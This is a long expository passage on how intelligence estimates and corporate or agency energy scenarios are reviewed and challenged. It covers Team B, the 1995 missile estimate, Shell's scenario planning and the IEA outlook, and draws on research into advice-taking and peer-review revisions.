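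A red cell paper need not change the main assessment, because one group of analysts can call an event improbable while another explores how it could happen, and both can be right. The first group has no error to correct and no comment to answer.

An earlier director, William Colby, proposed a more formal, standing mechanism for challenging analysis after Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973. The agencies never created a unit for it or wrote a rule for when to use one, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article in the CIA's journal, though the lessons of that attempt later helped bring about the Red Cell.

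### How officials chose Team B

The most famous rival team grew out of a series of forecasting errors. Around 1960 the estimators' forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers were far too high, and later they were too low. In 1964 the estimators expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the Air Force, which usually gave higher figures, had dissented with only 600 to 900. The estimators' forecasts stayed too low for several more years.

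By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and other public figures, thought that the estimates still understated the Soviet threat. Its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" by outsiders. Colby resisted and offered an internal review of the CIA's record. The board's executive secretary later said that this review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had to accept the outside teams. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, repeats that account, and both he and the executive secretary had an interest in it.

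In 1976 Bush agreed to three "B Teams", on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the objectives team, led by Richard Pipes. Pipes was a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. The CIA had approached two other people before him.

Pipes insists that the CIA, not the board, looked for Team B's members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) records that board members took an active part in choosing them. On either account, the selection was one-sided. The CIA gave Pipes a list of mostly military officers and defence scientists. He took two names from it and proposed nine others, seven of whom the CIA accepted. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head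 of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. At the team's first meeting, Pipes handed out a board member's letter explaining the experiment's purpose, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

The instructions also favored a harsher view of Soviet aims. Pipes asked whether the team should judge between competing views or advocate one. He understood the answer to be that if the team disagreed with the estimate, it should make the strongest case it could. In the introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the members describe their task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimators thought. Nobody commissioned a team to see whether the same evidence supported a milder view.

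The Senate committee concluded that the team's one-sided membership made the outcome "predetermined". Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied in a separate statement that a one-sided team suited the purpose, which was to learn why earlier estimates had been so misleading. He argued that a similar team in 1962 would rightly have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

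Moynihan's point is a good defence of choosing advocates, but it limits what anyone can conclude from their report. Officials who ask able people for the strongest case on one side will usually get a strong one. They learn how far the evidence can support that side, but they still need somebody to compare that case with the case for the other side.

### What Team B argued, and how far the estimate moved

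Team B accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. American strategists believed that nuclear weapons were useful only to deter an attack, since either side could destroy the other in reply. Team B argued that the CIA's analysts had read the same belief into Soviet behaviour. It relied more on Soviet military writing and concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

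The team had the same intelligence data as the CIA's authors, but it decided not to write an alternative estimate and refused the CIA's request not to dwell on past mistakes. The committee later criticised the team for spending so much effort on old estimates when the agreed task was to produce alternatives to parts of the current one.

The official authors and the B Teams drafted separately and then met formally three times. The two sides exchanged arguments on air defences and missile accuracy, and the committee thought the outsiders made a constructive contribution there. They hardly changed each other's views on Soviet objectives. The CIA had sent fairly junior specialists to debate former generals and senior officials.

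*Declassified National Intelligence Estimates*, a CIA list, dates Team B's report to 1 December 1976 and the official estimate to 21 December. The fairest test of the team's influence is to compare that estimate with the ones before and after it, which Raymond Garthoff does in CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*:

| Estimates issued | What the estimators wrote about Soviet aims |
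|---|---|
| 1964 to 1968 | The Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles and bombers |
| 1969 | It wanted at least "rough parity" |
| January 1974 | It wanted no less than parity, and a margin of superiority if it could get one |
| November 1974 | It wanted equality and "some degree of strategic advantage" if possible |
| December 1976, after Team B | Its leaders hoped that their forces would give them more latitude in foreign policy |
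| March 1980 | It had approximate parity, and each side deterred the other |

The estimators had been moving towards a more pessimistic view since 1969, in response to the Soviet build-up. Their 1976 wording came close to the military services' dissent of two years earlier. By 1980 they had moved back. The committee found that a newspaper had incorrectly reported that Team B reversed the estimate.

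Garthoff judges that Team B had only a small direct effect on the estimates. Some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims became more guarded, and the military services felt encouraged to write a stronger dissent, while the State Department dissented in the opposite direction. Some later estimates of particular weapons seemed to follow Team B, but Garthoff attributes this to new evidence. The CIA published this history and had been Team B's main target, so a reader might be somewhat skeptical of it, but the sequence of estimates supports Garthoff's account.

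The team had more influence outside the document than within it. Somebody leaked its conclusions to the press. In 1978 Moynihan wrote that the team's view had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington within about a year. Senator Gary Hart saw the exercise as cover for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. According to a declassified CIA memo, interest in the exercise had created a demand for deeper study of Soviet objectives, which was expected to require outside scholars.

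### How both sides' claims fared

Team B's specific claims were largely wrong. The team expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The team overestimated the accuracy of two large Soviet missiles and predicted a mobile defence against ballistic missiles that never appeared. It criticised the official forecast of a small SS-16 mobile missile programme, but the Soviet Union deployed none of the missiles. Team B also described an accelerating military build-up when Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of spending, which they did not raise again for nine years.

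The agencies had no information that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound, and Team B treated this absence as ominous. Evidence of a programme would have alarmed the team as well, so this argument could hardly have failed.

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate were wrong. Team B's general complaint about mirror-imaging holds up better, and Garthoff's history contains an example. In 1960 the estimators expected the Soviet Union to want about 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. It eventually built 709. American analysts cared most about missiles that could hit the United States, and assumed that Soviet planners had the same priorities. Team B identified a real habit of thought, but tried to correct it by raising almost every estimate.

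The official analysts were not reliable either, as the missile forecasts of the 1960s show. Their later estimates were closer to the truth than Team B's, but the outsiders had good reason to ask questions. In 1986 Pipes presented the episode as part of a change in American strategy, because by then a secretary of defence had said openly that the country should prepare to prevail in a nuclear war. That is evidence that the argument won supporters in Washington, but not of what Soviet leaders wanted.

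### The missile estimate of 1995

A 1995 National Intelligence Estimate concluded that no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire, within fifteen years, a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous American states. Its reviewers asked only for a better argument for that conclusion.

On 12 October the vice chairman for estimates of the National Intelligence Council warned that the draft's analysis was too thin for so important a subject, and on 28 November the Senior Review Panel gave much the same warning. The estimate had already lost its original drafter and needed a new first draft, and the authors were hurrying to finish. The independent panel that later examined the estimate called any response to the two warnings "clearly superficial and inadequate". By the definitions used here, the authors overlooked the criticism.

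Congress had ordered that later examination after some members alleged political interference. Cerniello identifies those members as conservatives in *Panel Upholds NIE Assessment of Ballistic Missile Threat to U.S*. Robert Gates, a former Director of Central Intelligence, chaired the panel, which included Jasper Welch, a veteran of Team B. In its report, CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), the panel unanimously found no sign of politicisation. It called the estimate politically naive but its main conclusion sound.

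The panel thought the authors had a stronger case than they presented. They could have pointed out that China took more than twenty years to develop its intercontinental missile, and that nobody had ever built a multi-stage long-range missile without flight tests, which other countries can observe. The panel also found their reasoning inconsistent. They hardly considered why a country might want long-range missiles because they thought such countries would find them too difficult to build, yet they accepted that a cruise missile fired from near the American coast was feasible and dismissed it because they saw no motive. The panel called leaving Alaska and Hawaii out of the main judgement "foolish from every possible perspective".

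In *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), the GAO, Congress's own auditor, objected that the estimators had worded their main judgement as if it were 100 per cent certain, despite their own caveats and gaps in evidence.

The Gates panel and the auditors reviewed the 1995 estimate after it was finished, so they could affect only the next one, in 1999. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* reports that in July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea, Iran and Iraq were moving faster than expected by importing technology and skipping long test programmes. The 1999 estimate covered several subjects neglected in 1995, including the conversion of space rockets into missiles, foreign technology and attack from the sea. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, written by supporters of missile defence, gives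 the commission much of the credit.

The commission was not the only reason for the fuller treatment. The Gates panel had already asked for more on attack from the sea and on sales by Russia or China, and North Korea had fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998. The fuller treatment also did not produce a better headline forecast. The 1995 judgement was right, since no such country had a working missile of that range by 2010. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017.

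### How well can readers judge an analysis?

The 1995 readers agreed with one another, but studies suggest that a single reader's verdict on an intelligence paper is not very reliable. After the failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, ODNI adopted nine standards of good analysis, such as explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. Its evaluators score finished papers against these standards.

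*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) tested whether people can apply the standards consistently. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 means all raters gave each paper the same score and values near 0 mean the scores are almost no help in telling papers apart.

In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students read the scoring guide for about half an hour and then scored 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three raters for each report. Agreement among the raters was 0.294. The students' scores had a correlation of 0.293 with ratings by experienced people from the project that had produced the reports.

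In the second, 36 new students first spent 45 minutes in small groups, settling on a joint score for a practice report. They then individually scored 13 of the reports that had caused the most disagreement. Agreement rose to 0.612 among the ten reports that had three raters, and the correlation with the experienced raters rose to 0.614. A short calibration session seems to help, but ten reports is a very small sample, and the plausible range for 0.612 runs from below zero to 0.89. With a different way of weighting the standards, agreement was 0.491.

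A larger experiment by members of the same research group, in which fifteen raters scored 64 reports, gives firmer evidence on how many raters are needed. Reliability was 0.37 for one person's scores, 0.61 for the average of three people's scores, and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. Van Gelder (2019), a member of the group, points out in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* that the official method already specifies three raters, but that outsiders do not know how reliable it is on real intelligence papers.

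These results concern grades. One reader is enough to notice that a paper left out Hawaii, but a judgment that its reasoning is "poor" probably needs a second opinion. The researchers also did not test whether high-scoring papers made better forecasts.

Artner and colleagues studied a different kind of check, the structured techniques analysts use to challenge their own thinking while they write. These include listing key assumptions, comparing rival explanations and splitting into a Team A and a Team B. The researchers interviewed managers and analysts, and read 63 finished papers from 2013 and 2014. They found techniques in 18 of the papers: six of 29 long CIA assessments, four of 14 National Intelligence Council papers, and eight of 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on selected issues. Some analysts may have used a technique without saying so.

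The papers that used analytic techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, most of which assumed that current trends would continue. The techniques may explain the difference, but the researchers knew which papers used them, and analysts may choose them for questions that are already open-ended. The researchers did not check the papers' accuracy, and they found little earlier evidence to rely on. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved analysts' accuracy in one of two experiments published in 2000 and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment, comparing rival hypotheses reduced bias only among people with no intelligence background.

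The debate has since shifted to whether scoring against the official standards is worthwhile. The National Intelligence University (2024) describes critics who consider the standards too elementary and the scoring a relic of production-line thinking, but finds that many critics still prefer the standards to what came before.

### A separate alternative or a revision

A comment has to respond to something in the draft, and authors can answer even a challenge to a premise by adding a few words, as in the battery scenario. A red cell can change the premise without the authors' consent and write a full alternative scenario, which no comment log contains and which the authors cannot reduce to a subordinate clause. For example, it can describe a Europe in which battery prices stalled, including which companies survived and who paid for the grid.

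The red cell's freedom also explains why the main text can stay unchanged. No one has to reply to its papers, and there is no record of what the forecasters thought of them. Team B's members had to state on their report that it was neither agreed national intelligence nor the director's view. Among the outsiders in 1976, the two technical teams helped the drafting most. Their narrower questions let both sides argue point by point, as reviewers and authors do in a good comment log.

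The Gates panel recommended both revision and separate analysis for the missile estimate. It listed what the authors should have added and called for a standing Red Team of technically inventive people to keep looking for ways the threat could emerge sooner. Revision can fix a thin argument or an inconsistency, as in the estimate's treatment of cruise missiles. A separate paper works better for exploring what an opponent might do that the authors have not imagined, because that can't be edited into a sentence about what is likely.

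Dissents offer a compromise because readers find the alternative view in the same document, but their form matters. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained in 1978 that the estimators had for years confined dissenting views to small footnotes and had only recently begun to print them alongside the main text.

A separate alternative forecast is also less useful when readers have no way to choose between it and the main one. Artner and colleagues read a CIA paper that set out a Team A and a Team B view of one country's politics. They could not tell whether analysts really disagreed or had just been assigned sides, and the paper listed no events that would show which view was becoming more likely. They thought it more useful as an internal exercise than as a paper for senior officials. The original Team B, for all its faults, did better with its Backfire forecast, which gave a number and a date, so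 anyone could later see that it was wrong.

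## How do companies test their scenarios before using them?

Company planners write scenarios for managers who have to make investments, so those managers are the main reviewers from outside the planning team. Officials, by contrast, can put a red cell's paper aside without replying.

Companies rarely publish their drafts or the comments on them. The best-documented case is the oil company Shell, and most of the evidence comes from people who worked there. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), a *Harvard Business Review* article, describes work that Wack led himself. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) draws on interviews with almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work, but Wilkinson had spent nearly a decade on the team and Kupers had been a senior executive at the company. These accounts are useful for learning what the planners did and how managers reacted, but less reliable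 on whether scenarios improved Shell's decisions. Wack, for example, presents even the failures as steps toward a better set of scenarios.

### Three attempts at Shell

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that business would go on much as before. Longer-range studies soon cast doubt on that assumption. Demand for oil was growing so fast that the Middle East would have to fill the gap in supply, but governments there had good reasons to limit production. In 1971 Shell began to experiment with scenarios.

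Wack's team first gave top managers four scenarios. One continued the existing forecasts. The other three assumed much higher taxes by oil-producing governments, economic growth at half the expected rate, or a shift to coal and nuclear power. The managers found nothing in them to act on. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, so Wack did not think they were afraid of uncertainty. But geologists gave them theories and comparable sites for judging where to drill, while the scenarios listed outcomes without any basis for judging between them.

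The team then studied what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but more income than it could usefully spend, while Indonesia needed the money but had much less oil. The team found no country with both large reserves and a large need for income, so none had a motive to pump as much as the forecasts required.

In September 1972 Shell's planning team presented six new scenarios. Three began with a disruption in oil supply around 1975, and the other three described what would have to happen to avoid one. One of these needed three "miracles", the first in exploration. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30 per cent in each region. If four regions all had to succeed, and their chances were independent, the combined chance would be below 1 per cent.

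This persuaded top managers to extend scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies. But Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the following months. He doesn't explain how he reached that estimate.

For 1973 the planners treated the disruption as certain and dropped the three scenarios that avoided it. Economies were booming again, which ruled out the scenario in which low growth prevented the disruption, and talks with governments had convinced the team that governments would react only after a crisis began. The planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, so that managers who still doubted the timing could work out how much they would regret preparing too early. A new oil facility took about five years to build and fifteen to pay off.

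Managers' reactions therefore led to large changes in the scenarios' structure. The premise that producers would restrict supply came from Shell's earlier studies, but the planners now stated it more firmly. The managers' indifference was not evidence that a disruption was coming, and planners who make a forecast firmer because readers ignore it could do the same with a wrong one. Shell's forecast proved right when an oil embargo began in October 1973. Wack writes that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts, so the effect of the redesigned scenarios cannot be separated from the effect of the crisis.

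### Interviews, rewrites and invited outsiders

Top managers largely ignored Shell's scenarios in the 1980s. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, some people blame the team for not listening to executives, and others think the scenarios covered too much about the world and too little about energy. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, started interviewing managers before writing the scenarios. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent six months on more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each.

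Interviews of this kind come before there is a draft, so they can affect the choice of subject, which is hard to change later. Authors can also learn from them what their readers want to hear. Wilkinson and Kupers consider the approach effective because Shell's leaders rarely dismissed a scenario as irrelevant or too dangerous to share. They mention in parentheses that leaders sometimes asked for rewrites, which would be the closest thing Shell has to a comment log, but they give no examples.

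In the mid-1970s Shell's team usually offered three scenarios, but managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the team normally offered two. In the mid-1980s Shell's chairman, Lo van Wachem, told the team to consider environmental concerns. This took years, but one of the two 1989 scenarios was called "Sustainable World".

Involving managers more closely may have a drawback. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that senior leaders had more ownership of Shell's later scenarios, which had a much deeper impact but were perhaps less farsighted.

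*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005), co-written by two people who worked for Shell, reports that the company kept its scenarios internal in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s it began to hold workshops with outsiders and incorporate their views. Shell also built scenarios with state oil companies in countries such as Nigeria and Oman, and with the Chinese government. One team member recalled that getting Chinese officials to think beyond the official plan was "like pulling teeth".

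Most of these outsiders were contributors more than reviewers, and a partner in a joint project may have reasons to hold back criticism. Since 1992 Shell has released shorter versions of its global scenarios to the public, but only after giving itself time to benefit from the full ones. So its managers might already have acted on the scenarios before an outside critic could object.

### Did managers decide differently?

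By 2005, according to Cornelius and colleagues, anyone proposing a Shell investment had to show that it could withstand both the global scenarios and a narrower one for the project or country. This rule makes scenarios harder to ignore, but it is not evidence that the resulting decisions are better. Shell still made some costly investments that failed, according to a profile of Wack in strategy+business.

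Wilkinson and Kupers think that the narrower scenarios led directly to better decisions and the global ones only indirectly. They also found no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors, and they call its foresight about the oil crises partly "mythology". This admission is more credible because they are otherwise enthusiastic about the method.

A survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz found that formal foresight work helps companies notice and interpret change, influence others and learn. But a survey of perceived benefits can't show what the same managers would have decided without the work. The introduction to a management journal's special issue, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (2026), still describes the effects of scenario planning as hard to define and measure.

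Measuring a change in judgement would require a different design. Suppose sixty managers at a power company each say how much they would spend on new grid lines and how sure they are. Half then read the scenario in which cheap batteries take most European households off the grid, half read an ordinary price forecast, and both groups answer again. If only the first group cut its planned spending or became less sure, the scenario would probably be the reason, though this would not show that the new answers were better. The accounts of Shell describe no such test. Jaworski's interviews could have supplied the first set of answers, but Wilkinson and Kupers mention no second round. The closest figure is Wack's "no more than a third", which measures action rather than judgement and has no comparison group.

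### What MIT checked for Shell

Shell's published scenarios have also had a narrower assessment. In March 2023, Shell released two scenarios, Sky 2050 and Archipelagos. That month, Sokolov, Paltsev and colleagues (2023), in a climate research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calculated how much the world would warm in each, in *Temperature Implications of the 2023 Shell Energy Security Scenarios*. They took Shell's emissions as given and ran a climate model 400 times for each scenario, varying uncertain quantities such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

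In Sky 2050, the world stops adding carbon dioxide to the air by 2050. The middle estimate of warming peaks at 1.67°C in 2051 and falls to 1.24°C by 2100. In Archipelagos, countries put their own security first, and warming reaches 2.22°C.

Two of the six authors worked for Shell, which also supplied the data and some of the money, though according to the paper MIT is responsible for the analysis. The calculation does test whether Sky 2050 meets a climate target. Warming in the scenario stays above 1.5°C for about 40 years, and the model gives only an 18 per cent chance of never exceeding that level. But the calculation cannot show whether emissions could fall as fast as Shell assumed.

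The researchers did question one assumption. Sky 2050 relies on restoring forests and other natural stores of carbon, and good projects may be scarce, so they ran a variant in which this work came 20 years late. Peak warming rose by 0.07°C, and carbon dioxide emissions reached net zero in 2056 instead of 2050. Sky 2050 itself kept the faster schedule.

The researchers must have had Shell's figures by the time of release, so Shell could have adjusted the scenarios in response to their results before releasing them. The paper mentions no adjustment. Two years earlier, *Changing the Global Energy System* (Paltsev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2021) assessed the previous set in the same way, with the same two Shell co-authors.

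When Shell did substantially change a scenario, Archipelagos, in January 2026, it gave a different reason. Shell (2026) explains that trade barriers and regional conflicts may keep countries burning coal for much longer. Shell's *Articles about climate science* puts the updated scenario's warming in 2100 at around 2.5°C. The company was responding to current events, and there is no sign that a reviewer asked for the change.

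### The *World Energy Outlook*

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, is more open about who reviews its scenarios. In *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), the agency thanks departments of nine governments and the European Commission for commenting on drafts or contributing to them. It also names 80 individual experts, including employees of Shell, BP and ExxonMobil, a campaigner from Climate Action Network International, and Glen Peters, one of the critics of the IPCC's highest emissions scenario. The agency separately thanks Shell for its support and cooperation. But the IEA does not print the comments or its replies, so readers cannot tell what any of these people changed.

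One visible change to the 2025 edition matches a public complaint. The IEA brought back its Current Policies Scenario, which it had dropped in 2020. That scenario counts only policies already in force, and oil demand in it reaches 113 million barrels a day by 2050, about 13 per cent above the 2024 level. In the Stated Policies Scenario, which also counts firm plans, demand peaks around 2030.

Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, had called the IEA's projections of a peak "nonsensical", and Inspectioneering (2025), a trade publication, notes that the United States is the agency's largest funder. Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an analysis of the 2025 edition, says the scenario returned after pressure from the Trump administration. Inside Climate News' *International Energy Report Projects a Slower Transition to Renewables* reports that the IEA did not respond when asked whether that pressure had played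 a part.

The scenario is also useful for analysis because it shows readers what might happen if governments adopted no further policies. The US Department of Energy was among the official reviewers, so the same objection may have reached the authors in writing as well as through the press. A comment log would show whether it did and how the authors answered.

The IEA kept the scenario that critics disliked and added another, much as the ScenarioMIP team added a seventh emissions scenario when a reviewer asked for one. In their think-tank report *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, Atkinson and Sieminski welcomed the restored scenario but objected that many of the remaining assumptions were improbable.

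In 2026 a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil exports, caused what the International Energy Agency (IEA) called the largest energy shock in history. The main scenarios in the agency's new edition nevertheless changed little, according to *IEA*, Carbon Brief's analysis of that edition (Evans, 2026). The agency explored a stronger response to the crisis in a separate "case".

### Criticisms that companies rarely invite

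Company planners seem to respond to complaints that a scenario is irrelevant, hard to believe or impossible to act on. They have strong reasons to, because managers can ignore their work. Planners can also learn from how managers use a scenario, as AI forecasters learn from watching players in a tabletop exercise.

But believability to users is a doubtful standard for a document meant to unsettle them. Wack included a business-as-usual scenario in the first set because managers might reject the set if every future in it looked alien. This was a sensible tactic, but it gave the managers' existing views a place in the set whether or not the evidence supported them.

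Review by users is less likely to reveal assumptions that the whole company shares. In 2007 Shell's planners built a detailed model of the world energy market. Wilkinson and Kupers list three developments that did not fit it: the 2008 financial crisis, the American shale gas boom, and Germany's decision to move faster to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. They warn that users can trust a large model too much, partly because its basic assumptions are hard to change. A reviewer with no stake in the model could not have predicted the date of Fukushima, but could have asked what would happen in the model if a large country closed its nuclear plants early. The model was still useful in 2008, when the team used it to trace the effects of a deep recession and presented new scenarios to executives within days of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers.

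Managers also cannot easily tell when their company's historical figures differ from everyone else's. IEF (2026), an International Energy Forum report comparing published energy outlooks, argues for systematic peer review that would put the outlooks' historical data, timeframes and methods on a common basis. Reviewers could find such differences without knowing the company's strategy, so the company could show them the data tables before publication and keep the rest of the scenario private.

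## Why do authors take some criticisms and leave others?

In the cases so far, reviewers often got authors to change wording but hardly ever a premise. Part of the reason is that people usually move less than halfway towards someone else's opinion, as psychologists have found in laboratory experiments. Time also matters, because some changes take minutes and others take months. Studies that compare drafts of journal articles with the published versions show which parts authors are willing to change.

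### How far people move towards advice

In a typical experiment, a person estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, sees someone else's estimate and then gives a final answer. Psychologists summarise the result as the **weight of advice**:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

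Suppose a forecaster's median year for some event is 2027, meaning they think it equally likely to happen before or after then. A reviewer says 2035, eight years later. If the forecaster gives the reviewer's estimate a weight of 0.3, they move 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 years, to about 2029. A weight of 0.5 would have moved them to 2031.

An early review of these experiments put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025). *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 people and found an average of 0.39, which would move the forecaster to about 2030. The true average may be lower, because its tests suggested that studies finding low weights were less likely to be published. The average may also be too high because experimenters usually record a move away from the advice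 as zero, though few people make one.

The average weight people give to advice can combine different kinds of behaviour. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice studies and found three clusters of people: those who kept their first answer, those who adopted the advice outright and those who compromised. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, nearly a fifth of investors changed nothing after receiving a recommendation. The rest gave it an average weight of 0.51, so the average for the whole group was 0.41. If ten forecasters predict 2027 and a reviewer suggests 2035, an average weight of 0.3 could mean that all ten moved to about 2029, or that seven stayed at 2027 and three moved to 2035.

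The size of the disagreement matters too. In one study that Himmelstein reanalysed, people estimating distances between European capitals gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. A reviewer whose predicted date is very far from the forecaster's may therefore have less influence than one whose date is moderately different, even if both give good reasons.

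### Why people hold back

Researchers have several explanations for why people discount advice, and all of them can be true at once. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, people may stay too close to the first number they thought of, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes the effect to confidence in one's first answer combined with little trust in the advice.

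People also give advice more weight when they expect the adviser to be good. Bailey and colleagues found average weights of 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Paul Edwards has remarked that IPCC chapter teams may take a comment more seriously when a senior scientist has signed it, which fits this pattern. The modest advantage of comments from an author's own country may also fit.

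These experiments differ from outside review in ways that could raise or lower the weight given to advice. In 111 of the 129 groups that Bailey and colleagues analysed, participants dealt with the adviser through a computer, and they usually saw only a number from a stranger. A reviewer can explain why 2027 is too early and cite a study, which gives the author some of the reasons behind the advice. People also moved further on subjective or uncertain questions, such as share prices, than on questions with a definite answer (weights of 0.55 and 0.35 when they knew nothing about the adviser's quality). The uncertainty of forecasts about the 2030s could therefore lead authors to move further, but an author who has spent months building a model will usually be surer of the result than a participant guessing a share price, and confident people take less advice.

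### What changes in a manuscript

Weight of advice applies only to numbers, but most review comments are about text. Researchers can study comments on text through journal review, because some journals publish the reviewers' comments and many authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper from before review.

Stephen (2022), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, studied 40 articles from three journals in public health, psychology and research integrity. Reviewers and editors made 1,320 comments that called for a response, and authors changed the manuscript after 82 per cent of them. The rate depended heavily on the request:

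| Request | Comments | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss the study's limitations | 37 | 97% |
| Reword a passage | 113 | 94% |
| Move or reorganise material | 77 | 92% |
| Justify a decision | 60 | 77% |
| Consider a new topic | 32 | 63% |
| Fix a problem with the method | 31 | 52% |
| Use suggested literature | 69 | 45% |
| Run a different or additional analysis | 43 | 37% |

Authors gave a reason for 78 per cent of the comments they did not act on. In the terms used for the IPCC logs, they absorbed about 82 per cent of the comments, rejected 14 per cent and overlooked 4 per cent. One person sorted all the comments, so these figures are approximate.

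The rate of 82 per cent is far above the 31 per cent that Crippa and Bayer found for government comments on an IPCC summary, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Crippa and Bayer left out purely editorial comments, which authors accept most readily. Journal authors also have a stronger reason to comply, since the editor can refuse to publish the article. A journal author who disagrees can still submit elsewhere. *Strategies for revising and resubmitting papers to refereed journals* surveyed 249 business and management scholars, some of whom would do so under certain circumstances, sometimes without revising at all. Scenario authors rarely need to go elsewhere, because they can refuse an adviser's suggestion with at most a sentence of explanation.

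Many accepted comments can add up to a small change. Stephen scored each preprint's similarity to its published article from 0 to 1, based on how often each word appeared, and 95 per cent of the pairs scored at least 0.9. This measure misses some important revisions, such as changing "will" to "may".

In the social sciences, authors mostly revise the framing, meaning the theory they claim to test and the literature they claim to add to. Strang and Dokshin (2019), in *Peer Review and the Production of Scholarly Knowledge*, compared 38 articles in a management journal with their original submissions. Authors had heavily rewritten the theory and discussion sections but changed the methods little.

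Teplitskiy, in *Frame Search and Re-search* (2015), found the same pattern in 30 sociology articles by comparing each with an earlier conference paper. Among the 23 examined more closely, an average of 59 per cent of the variables in the conference paper survived into the published article, but only 31 per cent of the references in the theory section did. The figure for variables probably understates how stable the analysis was, because Teplitskiy counted a variable as new even if the authors had only recoded it. In one conference paper, the authors predicted that women leading voluntary groups would work fewer hours than men, but their data showed otherwise, and in the published article they predicted that women would work more.

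The literature and the stated theory had therefore changed to fit the results. A scenario team could similarly keep its date and find a better argument for it.

Main findings change less often, though the rate varies. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared the abstracts of 184 biomedical preprints with those of the published articles:

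- More than half had small changes that softened, strengthened or slightly altered a main conclusion.
- A main conclusion changed substantially in 17 per cent of the papers on COVID-19 and 7 per cent of the others.
- In one paper, a main conclusion contradicted the earlier version.

All of these articles had reached a journal by the end of April 2020, so the sample favours papers that passed review quickly and perhaps needed little correction. Other studies found more change. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* followed 139 studies of treatments and other measures, and found that the conclusion in the abstract changed in 24 per cent and the results in 30 per cent. *An evaluation of the preprints* compared 60 preprints about the 2022 mpox outbreak with their published versions, and found that 73 per cent changed some detail of the methods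 and 42 per cent highlighted different results in the abstract.

Review did not cause all of these changes. In the COVID-19 treatment studies, a third of the changes in results came with a change in the number of patients, so new data probably explain many of them. Many of the comparisons were between two versions of a preprint, with no journal involved. Stephen found that about 15 per cent of changes to citations had no matching comment from a reviewer. Experiments could separate these causes, but Boudreau (2026) points out in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that researchers have done little causal work on peer review.

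Most of these comparisons also leave out papers that no journal accepted. Journal reviewers can recommend rejection, so review may stop bad findings even if it never changes one in a published article.

### What a change costs, and when

In Stephen's study, the requests that authors most often refused, such as new analyses, were generally the ones that took the most work. Teplitskiy explains the sociology results in a similar way, saying that data are "expensive" whereas an author can replace a theoretical frame fairly easily. *Tips and tricks for addressing and responding to peer reviews*, a 2026 guide, also encourages authors to think about effort. It tells them to "pick your battles" and to consider simply making an easy change when a reviewer has a fair point.

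The battery scenario shows how quickly the costs rise. These estimates are invented, for a team with three weeks left before publication:

| Change | Work for the team | Possible in three weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "leave the grid" with a clearer phrase | 10 minutes | Yes |
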